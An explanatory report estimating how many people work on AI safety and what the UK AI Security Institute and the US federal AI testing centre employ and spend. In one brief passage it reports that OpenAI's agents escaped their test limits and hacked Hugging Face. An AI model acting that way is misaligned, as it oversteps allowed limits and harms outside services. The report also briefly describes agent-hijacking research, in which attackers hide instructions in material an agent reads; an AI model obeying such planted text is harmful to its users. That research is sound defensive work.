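In March 2026 Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, tried to find out how many people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies wouldn't tell her, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. According to Mint's reprint of her column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Glass.ai found 373 people working full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy, about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) calls the result a rough estimate.

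Six months earlier, McAleese had counted 85 people at the first three of these companies. At Anthropic alone, Glass.ai found 119 people and he had found 40. Hiring explains only part of the difference, because Anthropic's staff has been growing by about 170% a year, or 64% in six months, which would have raised his count to only about 65.

Most of the remaining difference probably comes from definitions. Besides the full-time technical teams that McAleese counted, Glass.ai looked for people who keep AI tools secure and people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis. To give the companies the benefit of the doubt, it also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and even bug bounty participants, who are usually outsiders paid for each flaw they find.

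Replacing McAleese's 85 with 373 would raise his technical total from 604 to about 890. Tripling his own figures for all three companies would add less. Some of the extra people do work he meant to exclude, but the companies clearly make up a larger share of the total than they do in his count.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told Olson that the estimate was too low but again declined to give a better one. xAI didn't reply. Anthropic said that the figure of 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI, and that safety was part of all its key teams rather than a separate function. None of the companies appears to have published its own count in 2025 or 2026.

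Anthropic's explanation is convenient for the company, but safety work is hard to separate from other work. For example, OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from its models. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that the head of the team had left the role to become an intern in a healthcare group at the company. A spokesperson said several teams now shared the preparedness work, and that the former head would probably stay involved "in some capacity". Someone counting from team pages would have removed the whole team, even if most of its members kept doing the same work.

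Training teams are even harder to count. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a technical approach to safety. It also notes that developers use it on most leading models. By that standard, much of a company's training staff does safety work, although the same training makes the product more pleasant to use and easier to sell.

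The guide also lists information security, because without it a thief could copy a dangerous model. But an engineer who protects the company's servers is protecting the model, the payroll and the customers' data, so she would struggle to say how much of her week goes on AI safety. So would a product manager who decides how a chatbot should respond to a user in distress.

Another problem with the 3.4% figure is that it falls whenever a company hires salespeople. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job adverts over a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Adverts can't replace the missing staff figures, because one advert may lead to ten hires or none.

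Published research is a poor substitute for staff numbers at companies. Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety?* used an AI model to classify by title 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. One commenter pointed out that Finke had apparently missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, so at least some of the fall may not be real. Another objected that the companies rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety probably makes up a larger share of their publications than of their staff's work.

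### Papers and profiles

Academics rarely appear on the team pages of safety organisations, but some are among the more than 300 researchers McAleese found using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar. The tag doesn't show how much of their time researchers spend on AI governance. A law professor with one paper on AI liability can use it, and a full-time AI policy official may have no profile. The overlap between these researchers and McAleese's 500 governance FTEs is therefore unknown, so the two figures can't meaningfully be added.

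The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes data on research worldwide, counts papers instead. It trained a machine-learning model to find AI safety research in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023. Output rose by 312% over the period, or about 33% a year, close to the growth in staff that McAleese's tables imply. But AI research as a whole also grew quickly. Safety made up about 2% of it, the same share as in the previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, which found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022.

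ETO uses a very broad definition. The topics in its earlier edition included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, much of which McAleese would leave out. Its model also wrongly includes some papers, and the data omit articles published only in Chinese. ETO reports where authors work (30% of the articles had authors at American organisations and 12% at Chinese ones), but not how many there are.

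*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post, is a newer count with a narrower definition of AI safety, which puts fairness and general reliability in separate categories. It used an AI model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
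|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 8.3% |

The count of papers at three conferences includes 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023, while ETO found tens of thousands for the same period. Much of the gap is due to ETO covering the whole research literature. In 2023, safety papers made up fairly similar shares of the two sets, at 1.5% and about 2%.

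Between 2022 and 2025 the number of conference papers grew by about 150% a year, several times as fast as the staff of the organisations on McAleese's lists. Most of the new papers come from outside those organisations. The researchers checked each paper for a link to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found links for five of the nine papers from 2019, but for only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text they could retrieve. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which is far too few to change this result.

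Scaling up McAleese's count by the number of papers would almost certainly give too high a figure. If 604 FTEs produced 150 papers, then 954 papers would need about 3,800 FTEs. But safety organisations put much of their work into blog posts, reports and preprints, so they probably produce fewer conference papers per person than university groups do. The method is even worse for governance, which McAleese thinks makes up nearly half the field, because only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers are about policy and governance.

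Even a complete list of authors would not show how many FTEs the work took. Suppose two doctoral students spend six months on a paper, three colleagues help for two weeks each, and a professor meets the students for an hour a week. The paper has six authors but took only a little over one FTE. Advisers also inflate the count for companies. Google DeepMind's researchers are authors on 107 of the conference papers, but the company led only 42 of them. Someone who tests models for a government and publishes nothing would not appear in the list.

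### The estimate of "a few thousand"

80,000 Hours thinks the total of 1,100 may be too low because it only includes organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. It estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, though not all of them focus on power-seeking AI, meaning systems that try to gain control over people or resources. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026), written for 80,000 Hours, repeats the estimate. The risks in that article also include terrorists using AI to design biological weapons and small groups using it to seize lasting political power.

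Neither version gives a range or lists employers, but an older estimate suggests who the few thousand might be. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*, from January 2023, estimated that 400 people were working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It also estimated that another 800 people were in complementary roles, a figure it described as highly uncertain.

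If both groups had grown by a third a year, there would have been just under 1,000 people in direct work and about 2,900 in total by February 2026. So "a few thousand" makes most sense if it includes supporting roles or covers more kinds of risk than the 2023 estimate did. It is also a headcount, not an FTE figure. It and McAleese's 1,100 could therefore both be right.

80,000 Hours still considers the field small. It points out that the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

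### Trainees

Many people enter AI safety through a fellowship, a programme in which they do research under a mentor. MATS, one of the most prestigious, lasts 12 weeks. A spring 2026 review of hiring in the field projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will graduate from research fellowships in 2026. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The review also includes a guess that governance fellowships produce graduates "in the mid-hundreds" each year, but it is unclear whether the 2,000 to 2,500 includes them.

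Trainees do some safety research before they get a job. If all of them worked full-time for 12 weeks, they would contribute about 460 to 580 FTEs in 2026, not far short of McAleese's whole technical count. The real figure is certainly lower because some programmes are shorter. Most of the trainees are junior, but MATS still led 48 of the conference papers, more than any other organisation.

The size of the field depends more on what fellows do after they finish. MATS reports that 80% of the people who finished its programme before 2025 are working on AI safety or security. If the same share of graduates from every fellowship did so, 1,600 to 2,000 of the 2026 graduates would join the field, which is more than the total McAleese counted in 2025.

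For 1,600 people to join a field of 1,100 in a year, others would have to leave implausibly fast. McAleese's tables imply growth of 26–41% a year, which is a net gain of about 290 to 450 people. Even at the higher figure, 1,150 people would have to leave during the year, more than the field had at the start.

At least one of these figures must therefore be wrong. The table shows how far off each would have to be if the others were right. It leaves out people who leave the field and people who join without doing a fellowship, two omissions that affect the results in opposite directions.

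| Explanation | What it would take on its own |
|---|---|
| People attend several programmes | 3.5 to 7 programmes per person in one year |
| Fewer graduates find work in the field | 11–23% of graduates, not 80% |
| McAleese undercounted the field | 3,900 to 7,700 people, not 1,100 |

Nobody seems to have published figures on repeat attendance. It surely happens, since some of the programmes are quite similar, and anyone who attends two in 2026 is counted twice in the forecast. But it can't be the main explanation, because seven programmes as long as MATS would take 84 weeks, and even three and a half would take 42.

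The evidence is better that fewer graduates of other programmes stay. MATS has trained about 450 people in three and a half years, or roughly 130 a year, which would be only about 6% of the graduates expected in 2026. According to the review, the average share who stay across all fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and may well be lower, especially for short or remote programmes. A summary of alumni data from several other programmes also gave a figure of around 80%, but its author warned that it might be unreliable.

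*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) found that 78% of survey respondents were doing alignment work, but only 72 people responded, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. The share among all those alumni could have been anywhere between 36% and 90%, depending on what the others were doing. MATS's later figure of 80% has firmer support, because more than 200 alumni, at least 44% of everyone it has trained, work at well-known employers such as Anthropic, METR and the UK institute.

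MATS's 78% also includes interns and independent alignment researchers, whom McAleese leaves out. A job at an AI company doesn't prove that someone still works on safety. For example, MATS found that one of its alumni was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which gives models their initial training.

The number of jobs may be the tightest limit. McAleese's two lists include a total of 116 active organisations. To take on 1,600 to 2,000 graduates in a year, each would have to hire 14 to 17 people. But the typical technical organisation has a staff of five, and those on his 2022 list have grown only slightly since.

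Employers are also selective about junior staff. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about their needs. It recommended, among other things, that training programmes give people access to production codebases, the software that companies run, which suggests that graduates often lack practical experience. According to the spring review, organisations have so few senior people to supervise newcomers that they strongly favour applicants who can work alone. MATS's 80% covers people who graduated before 2025, when there were probably far fewer applicants for each job. The rate could easily fall as the number of graduates rises, even if the training is just as good.

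Based on the company estimates and conference papers, McAleese's total is almost certainly too low. But for an undercount to explain the whole discrepancy, the field would need to have at least 3,900 people, which is at the upper end of what "a few thousand" usually means.

A lower retention rate and a larger field together would more easily reconcile the fellowship figures with the staff counts. Suppose the field has 2,000 people, 40% of graduates find work in it, and 10% of existing staff leave each year. It would then gain 800 to 1,000 graduates and lose 200 people a year, and so grow by 30–40%, close to the growth in McAleese's tables. These inputs are guesses, but they show that both sets of figures can be roughly right if graduates of most programmes are much less likely than MATS alumni to find a job in the field.

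### The estimates side by side

The rows below use different units and definitions, so most of them can't show growth. McAleese's two totals come closest to a comparable pair.

| Estimate | Who or what it covers | Date | Source and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 people (100–1,500) | Work on existential risk from AI | 2022 | 80,000 Hours, cited by McAleese; from the AI Watch database |
| 400 FTEs | Technical and non-technical AI safety | 2022 | McAleese; guesses for each organisation, plus unaffiliated researchers |
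| 400 people (200–1,000), plus about 800 in complementary roles | Work on AI-related existential catastrophe | January 2023 | *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people* |
| 1,100 FTEs | Staff of AI safety organisations and company safety teams | September 2025 | McAleese; guesses for each organisation |
| Over 300 profiles | Researchers who use the tag "AI governance" | 2025 | McAleese; Google Scholar |
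| A few thousand people | Work on the most important risks from advanced AI | February 2026 | Qureshi; no range given |
| 373 people | Safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, broadly defined | March 2026 | Mint; Glass.ai's search of public sources |
| A few hundred people | Direct work on alignment | June 2026 | Guess in a forum comment on *PSA* |
| 2,000–2,500 people | Graduates of research fellowships in one year | 2026, forecast | Spring 2026 review of hiring |
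| 45,000 articles | AI safety research, very broadly defined | 2018–2023 | ETO; machine-learning classifier |
| 999 papers | AI safety papers at ICLR and ICML | 2026 | *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*; AI model reading titles and abstracts |

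## Staff and money at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute began in June 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. It now has "100+ technical staff" and £66 million a year, according to its website. It does not seem to publish its total headcount. Journalists quote larger sums for its funding, £240 million and £360 million, but these almost certainly cover several years.

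### Technical staff since 2023

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had one AI researcher when the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived to chair the taskforce, according to his account in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Later in 2023, DSIT told Parliament that the taskforce had 14 (answer republished by Parallel Parliament). *AI Safety Institute* (Hogarth, 2024) reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and a target of 50–60 by the end of the year.

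| Date | Number | Group | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | AI researchers in DSIT | AI Security Institute |
| Second half of 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the taskforce | Parallel Parliament |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers | Hogarth |
| May 2024 | Over 30 | Technical researchers | AI Security Institute |
| September 2025 | 50 | Technical FTEs | McAleese's guess |
| November 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff | AI Security Institute |

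The institute's own figures suggest steady hiring. It gained about 2.6 researchers a month up to May 2024, and about 2.3 a month over the next two and a half years. If growth was constant between the last two official figures, it would have had about 67 technical staff in September 2025, when McAleese guessed 50. Replacing 50 with 67 would add less than 3% to his technical total of 604.

The same line gives about 47 people at the end of 2024, slightly below Hogarth's target of 50. But the institute may have hired quickly in 2024 and slowed down afterwards. Its first annual review, Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, gave no staff figure, so it is unclear whether the institute met the target.

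The wording of the series also changes, from "technical researchers" in 2024 to "technical staff" in 2026, which may be a broader group. In August 2026 the institute advertised for a technical programme manager, who would get a technical allowance but did not need to be a machine-learning researcher. Someone in that role might count as technical staff but would not have counted as a researcher.

All the official figures are headcounts, so the full-time-equivalent total is probably lower. For example, Jade Leung, then the chief technology officer, began splitting her time between the institute and Number 10 in August 2025, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). Chris Summerfield, one of the research directors, also runs a laboratory at Oxford.

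Figures on the AI Security Institute's website may be out of date. In 2026, one page still gave the number of technical staff as "over 30", above news items from February of that year.

In early 2024, Hogarth's main measure of the institute's capacity was the team's combined years of experience in frontier AI, rather than the number of researchers. This "core KPI" (key performance indicator) rose from 150 to 168 between November and January. One recruit with 15 years' experience adds as much to the total as five with three years each. But the total also rises when nobody joins, because existing staff gain experience. A team of 23 would add about four years to the total in two months, roughly a fifth of the increase Hogarth reported.

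### Roughly 100 employees, or more than 100 technical staff?

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute had "roughly 100 employees". The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, and it also has policy, operations and strategy teams.

The newspaper most likely mistook a count of technical staff for the total. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* seems to have made the same mistake in 2024. It reported that the institute had "just over 30 London staff", but the institute had announced over 30 technical researchers.

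The newspaper could have been right, because some of the institute's staff may not be employees. Its careers page mentions people on secondments and consulting contracts. The institute also probably grew between May and November, but at 2.3 people a month it would have gained only about 14 technical staff, so the newspaper's count would leave few people for the three other teams in May.

No official staff total for the institute appears to be public. The closest figure is in a minister's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Bhatti, 2024), which put the institute and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate together at roughly 200 officials. The answer did not split the total, and the directorate also handled regulation, strategy and international work. In March 2026 the government was asked in the Lords about strengthening the institute's capacity and resources. Its reply, *Artificial Intelligence*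 (Lloyd, 2026), listed the institute's international partnerships but gave no figures for staff or money.

McAleese guessed that a third of the institute's people did non-technical work. If that is still right, 100 technical staff would mean a total of about 150.

### Four figures for the funding

The £240 million comes from the June 2025 Spending Review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it as part of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, and Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers 2026–27 to 2029–30. If the institute's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year. The government only announced the money in 2025, though Mint described it as money the institute got that year.

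The institute's own figure of £66 million a year is £6 million higher than the £60 million. The institute may get some money from outside the action plan, or the £66 million may be the budget for one particular year.

The New York Times did not explain its figure of £360 million. It equals the £240 million plus a £120 million increase in the October 2026 Budget, but the article came out five months before the Budget. The closest other match is the initial £100 million plus four years at £66 million, which makes £364 million. The institute could run for five and a half years on £360 million at its current rate, so the newspaper should not have put that figure next to a single year's funding for the US centre.

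HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes the £120 million as an "additional" investment in testing, research and technical standards, but does not state a period. It does for some other items, such as £23 million "over the next three years" for an institute that studies AI's effect on the economy. Professional Security (2026), which summarised the Budget, gave no period for the £120 million either. The institute's future budget depends heavily on the answer:

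| Period of the £120 million | Extra per year | Total, with the existing £66 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | £120 million | £186 million |
| 2 years | £60 million | £126 million |
| 3 years | £40 million | £106 million |
| 4 years | £30 million | £96 million |

Three years is a plausible guess, because funding that started in April 2027 would then end at the same time as the Spending Review settlement. Until the Treasury states the funding period, £66 million is the safest annual figure to quote.

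The institute also has priority access to publicly funded computing worth over £1.5 billion. This is the total value of national computing programmes and is separate from the institute's budget.

A count of the institute's staff would not include people doing related work planned elsewhere in government. The Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) go rogue. The Treasury also announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats.

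### Pay and recruitment

The advert for the programme manager, the AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), gives the full pay scale:

| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–35,150 | £65,000–75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–47,645 | £85,000–95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–53,380 | £105,000–115,000 |
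| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–60,395 | £125,000–135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up nearly half of the top salary. The institute also contributes 28.97% of base salary to each employee's pension, or about £21,600 at the top level. The post is outside the government's usual pay framework for digital and data specialists.

These salaries are high for the civil service but low for the AI industry. The New York Times reported that many of the staff had given up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. A larger budget would not close this gap by itself, because the pay scale limits what the institute can offer any one person. The institute can probably afford more people. Paying 150 people the top salary and pension contribution would cost about £25 million, less than 40% of its £66 million budget. The rest presumably goes on computing, grants, contractors and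 overheads.

The institute also competes for researchers by offering access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and the chance to publish. It uses well-known researchers to attract others. In July 2023 a potential recruit told Hogarth that the taskforce might never get someone like Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind. Irving joined as a research director about seven months later. Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led the governance team.

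The institute's hiring from companies whose models it tests can create conflicts of interest, as can its leaders' investments. Hogarth invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined.

The institute says it designed itself "like a startup in the government", with the agility of a private company. In practice this seems to mean higher pay, leaders from outside the civil service and freedom for researchers to choose their projects. Some civil service rules still apply. The programme manager role would require security clearance, for which applicants should normally have lived in the UK for the previous five years. A similar rule for researchers would make it hard to recruit directly from California.

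The institute was still hiring in the second half of 2026, but it does not appear to have published a staffing target since Hogarth's 50–60. It sought experts on AI-enabled crime in July 2025, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025). According to the August 2026 advert, the cyber team would have to work faster and run more complex evaluations over the next twelve months, but the advert did not include the number of people who would join it. The Treasury also did not say how many posts the £120 million would pay for.

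Demand for the staff's time is also growing. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published in December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluations. The institute also had to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.

The institute does not appear to publish a staff turnover rate, but its leadership has changed fairly often. Oliver Ilott was director in November 2024, Adam Beaumont at the end of 2025 and Henry de Zoete by September 2026. Jade Leung stepped back from her full-time post at the end of that month and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

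### Parliamentary scrutiny

Two committees of MPs wrote letters about AI in September 2026, but neither asked about the institute's staff or budget. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then proposed a date in the parliamentary recess. The institute may have been overstretched, or it may only have given the request a low priority.

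The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to AI minister Kanishka Narayan after OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the committee asked whether developers were testing their models well enough before release and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

Days later, an opposition leader raised a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute at Prime Minister's Questions, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. A Cabinet Office spokesperson replied that the UK had the "best-funded, best-resourced" institute in the world, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. The institute's funding and resources don't answer the complaint, because it can't test a model that a company won't share.

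A law could give the institute a right of access. In 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to put the institute on a statutory footing, which they called a critical step towards giving it the power and independence it needed. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute still had no regulatory power. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether it was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

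It is also unclear which department the institute now belongs to. Its website still listed it under DSIT on 30 November 2026, when it published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But both committees listed Narayan's departments as the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which suggests that DSIT no longer exists in its old form. The Cabinet Office has spoken for the institute and announced Leung's new role. The institute is separate from the new AI Taskforce, which Ilott runs from the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

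The website is probably out of date, as it was about staff numbers, but no announcement of a transfer seems to be available. Civil Service World described the institute in 2025 as a directorate of DSIT, so the institute probably does not publish separate accounts. Checking the £66 million against actual spending would first require identifying which body's accounts cover the institute.

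## Staff and money at the US federal AI testing centre

The US centre's funding is easier to trace than its staffing. Indirect evidence suggests a guess of between 25 and 40 people in mid-2026, which is probably right. The centre has since lost a director.

### Three names

The centre was first called the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST, it drafted guidelines for AI developers under that name and tested models before their release, in one case jointly with the UK institute. It also set up the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government who study AI's risks to national security. NIST lists the first members as the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health.

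Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into CAISI in June 2025. ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* reported that his department complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The centre stayed inside NIST and kept testing models, but it also became the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. Its other new tasks were to look for hidden backdoors in rival countries' AI systems and to oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

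Almost nothing else changed when the centre took its third name, CAISSI. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match the Commerce Department's 2025 wording nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name follows an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to comply with the same order.

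The renaming probably happened around the end of September 2026. NIST last edited its general page on AI, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on 30 September, and press reports were using "CAISSI" by 12 October. A House bill would give the centre a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would again be abbreviated as CAISI.

The centre's technical work has changed less than its official remit. In January 2025, under its first name, it published early experiments on "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. According to NIST (2026), the centre built a copy of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files so that it could test agents without exposing anyone's data. It later added a system that uses an evolutionary process to search automatically for stronger attacks, and used this to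 compare American and Chinese models. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models as it had under President Biden.

The task list gives cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" to concentrate on. It doesn't mention AI systems escaping their operators' control, which was one of the UK institute's four original subjects. The centre still works on that problem, and helped write federal guidance on it in October 2026.

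### The budget from 2024 to 2026

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Share of the loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | none | $10 million |
| 2025 | $10 million | $5 million | $15 million |
| 2026 | up to $10 million | $5 million | up to $15 million |

Without the loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, the centre's budget would have stayed flat while its list of tasks grew. The administration did not try to change this at first. In its budget submission for fiscal 2026, NIST (2025) requested no programme increases.

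The 2026 money also came late. President Trump signed the appropriation on 23 January 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. By then the fiscal year was nearly a third over, which makes it hard to plan a year's hiring.

ARI (2026), a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations, treats the centre's $10 million as part of the $55 million minimum for NIST's AI work in 2026. That leaves at least $45 million for AI work elsewhere in NIST.

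Much of that work probably takes place in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Its projects include tests of AI-generated text, images and video, and a study of the effects of AI systems in use. NIST is also preparing a benchmark for the tools that forensic examiners use to detect deepfakes. Some of this counts as AI safety under a broad definition like the UK government's. But the money for this work does not pay for the centre's staff, so quoting $55 million as the centre's budget overstates it more than fivefold.

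### What the figures for 2027 mean

| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| $28 million | The administration's request, according to NIST |
| $27 million | The same request, according to IFP |
| $20 million a year | The amount a House bill would authorise |
| About $100 million a year | Representative Obernolte's view of what the centre will eventually need |

None of these figures is an appropriation. The first two probably differ only in their base. Gates and Szakal show a $17 million increase from a base of $11 million, while IFP's figure equals the same increase added to the $10 million that Congress appropriated. The extra $1 million in NIST's base may be an adjustment for rising costs such as pay, which agencies often make before they add an increase.

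The request was a clear change of policy from the previous year's. The administration wanted to nearly triple the centre's budget while cutting the budget for NIST's laboratory programmes, which includes the centre's funding, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

The House draft gives NIST a much higher total than the request, but all of the extra money would go to a programme for small manufacturers and to local projects chosen by members of Congress. The laboratory programmes would get $725.4 million, slightly less than in the request. House Appropriations Committee Democrats put the cut from the 2026 level at $119 million. The House could still fund the centre's increase in full, but only by spending less on other NIST research.

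The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. The bill provides $81.1 billion, according to Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. That total covers many agencies, including NASA and the FBI, so it doesn't show how much the centre would get. The committee had also published the text of a stopgap, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027. Such acts normally let agencies keep spending at about the previous year's rate, which would be $10 million a year for the centre. Until Congress agrees on a full-year bill, that is a safer planning figure than $27 million or $28 million.

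Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, would authorise the $20 million each year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. Although the bill is meant to strengthen the centre, it would authorise less for 2027 than the administration had already requested.

The $20 million figure seems to reflect a House rule rather than an estimate of what the centre's work costs. The rule prevents bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the House appropriations committee, and Transformer reported that the ceiling was $20 million.

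Accounts differ on what happened to the larger sum. Transformer's sources said the rule had stopped amendments before anyone formally introduced them, whereas Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered his and then withdrew it. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. FedScoop reported that the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, would have voted for the $100 million. Members of both parties support a larger centre, but the committee postponed deciding how much larger it should be.

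### How many people work there

The best evidence on the centre's staff numbers is Transformer's mid-2026 report that the UK institute had "more than three times" as many staff. Transformer gave neither number, but if it meant three to four times, and the UK institute had 100 to 150 people, the centre had 25 to 50.

The upper end of this range seems too high given the budget. At IFP's estimate of $350,000 a year for each technical FTE, $15 million would pay for at most 43 people, and some of the money has to go on computing. A range of 25 to 40 is more plausible, though it relies on one journalist's phrase and an uncertain UK total.

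McAleese guessed that the centre had 10 full-time equivalent staff in September 2025. He may have undercounted, or the centre may have grown. Correcting his figure would add at most 30 people, or less than 3%, to his total for the whole field.

NIST's budget documents may contain an official staffing figure. The agency's submissions to Congress list the number of positions that each requested increase would fund, so the entry for the extra $17 million in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* should show how many people the centre planned to add, though not how many it already had.

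The centre also uses experts from other agencies, who would not appear in a count of its own employees. By May 2026, more than 10 agencies were taking part in the TRAINS Taskforce, which the centre leads. Their experts help test models for dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the centre would struggle to employ enough specialists itself.

Recruitment is a known problem. In March 2026 NIST asked its outside advisers how to hire talented AI researchers faster. H.R. 9363 might add another obstacle by capping the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap but withdrew that amendment too, saying the right number was not yet clear. If the cap stays and is low, the centre might not be able to hire many more testers even with extra money.

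The centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI, and Transformer reported that many people consider its technical staff among the strongest in Washington. But the Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the centre had "experienced departures", without saying how many. The team has 25 to 40 people, so three departures would be about a tenth of the staff.

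### Who runs the centre

The centre had three leaders between April and November 2026. The White House removed the first, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The director of NIST then took over as acting director while continuing to run the agency, and the centre still had no permanent leader in November.

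In about April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. *The Information* reported this, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* summarised the report on 12 October. By then, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary.

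A month later, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former government officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. Both accounts could be accurate if the officials now take direction from the White House while the Commerce Department still employs them. In that case, a headcount of the centre would include three people who work mostly for the White House.

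Critics told the Associated Press that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention, and perhaps more money. The second argument has some force, because the centre had little influence from inside the Commerce Department. But the White House has already removed one director within days, and the centre has no law of its own. Such a law would make interference harder, though it wouldn't rule it out.

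### When the centre stopped publishing its assessments

The order to stop publishing test results dates from about 9 June 2026, the date of a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in a letter from the Republican senator Ted Budd to Cairncross and Kratsios (Budd, 2026). The Associated Press wrote that Congress began asking in August about the halt, but Budd's letter is from 26 June.

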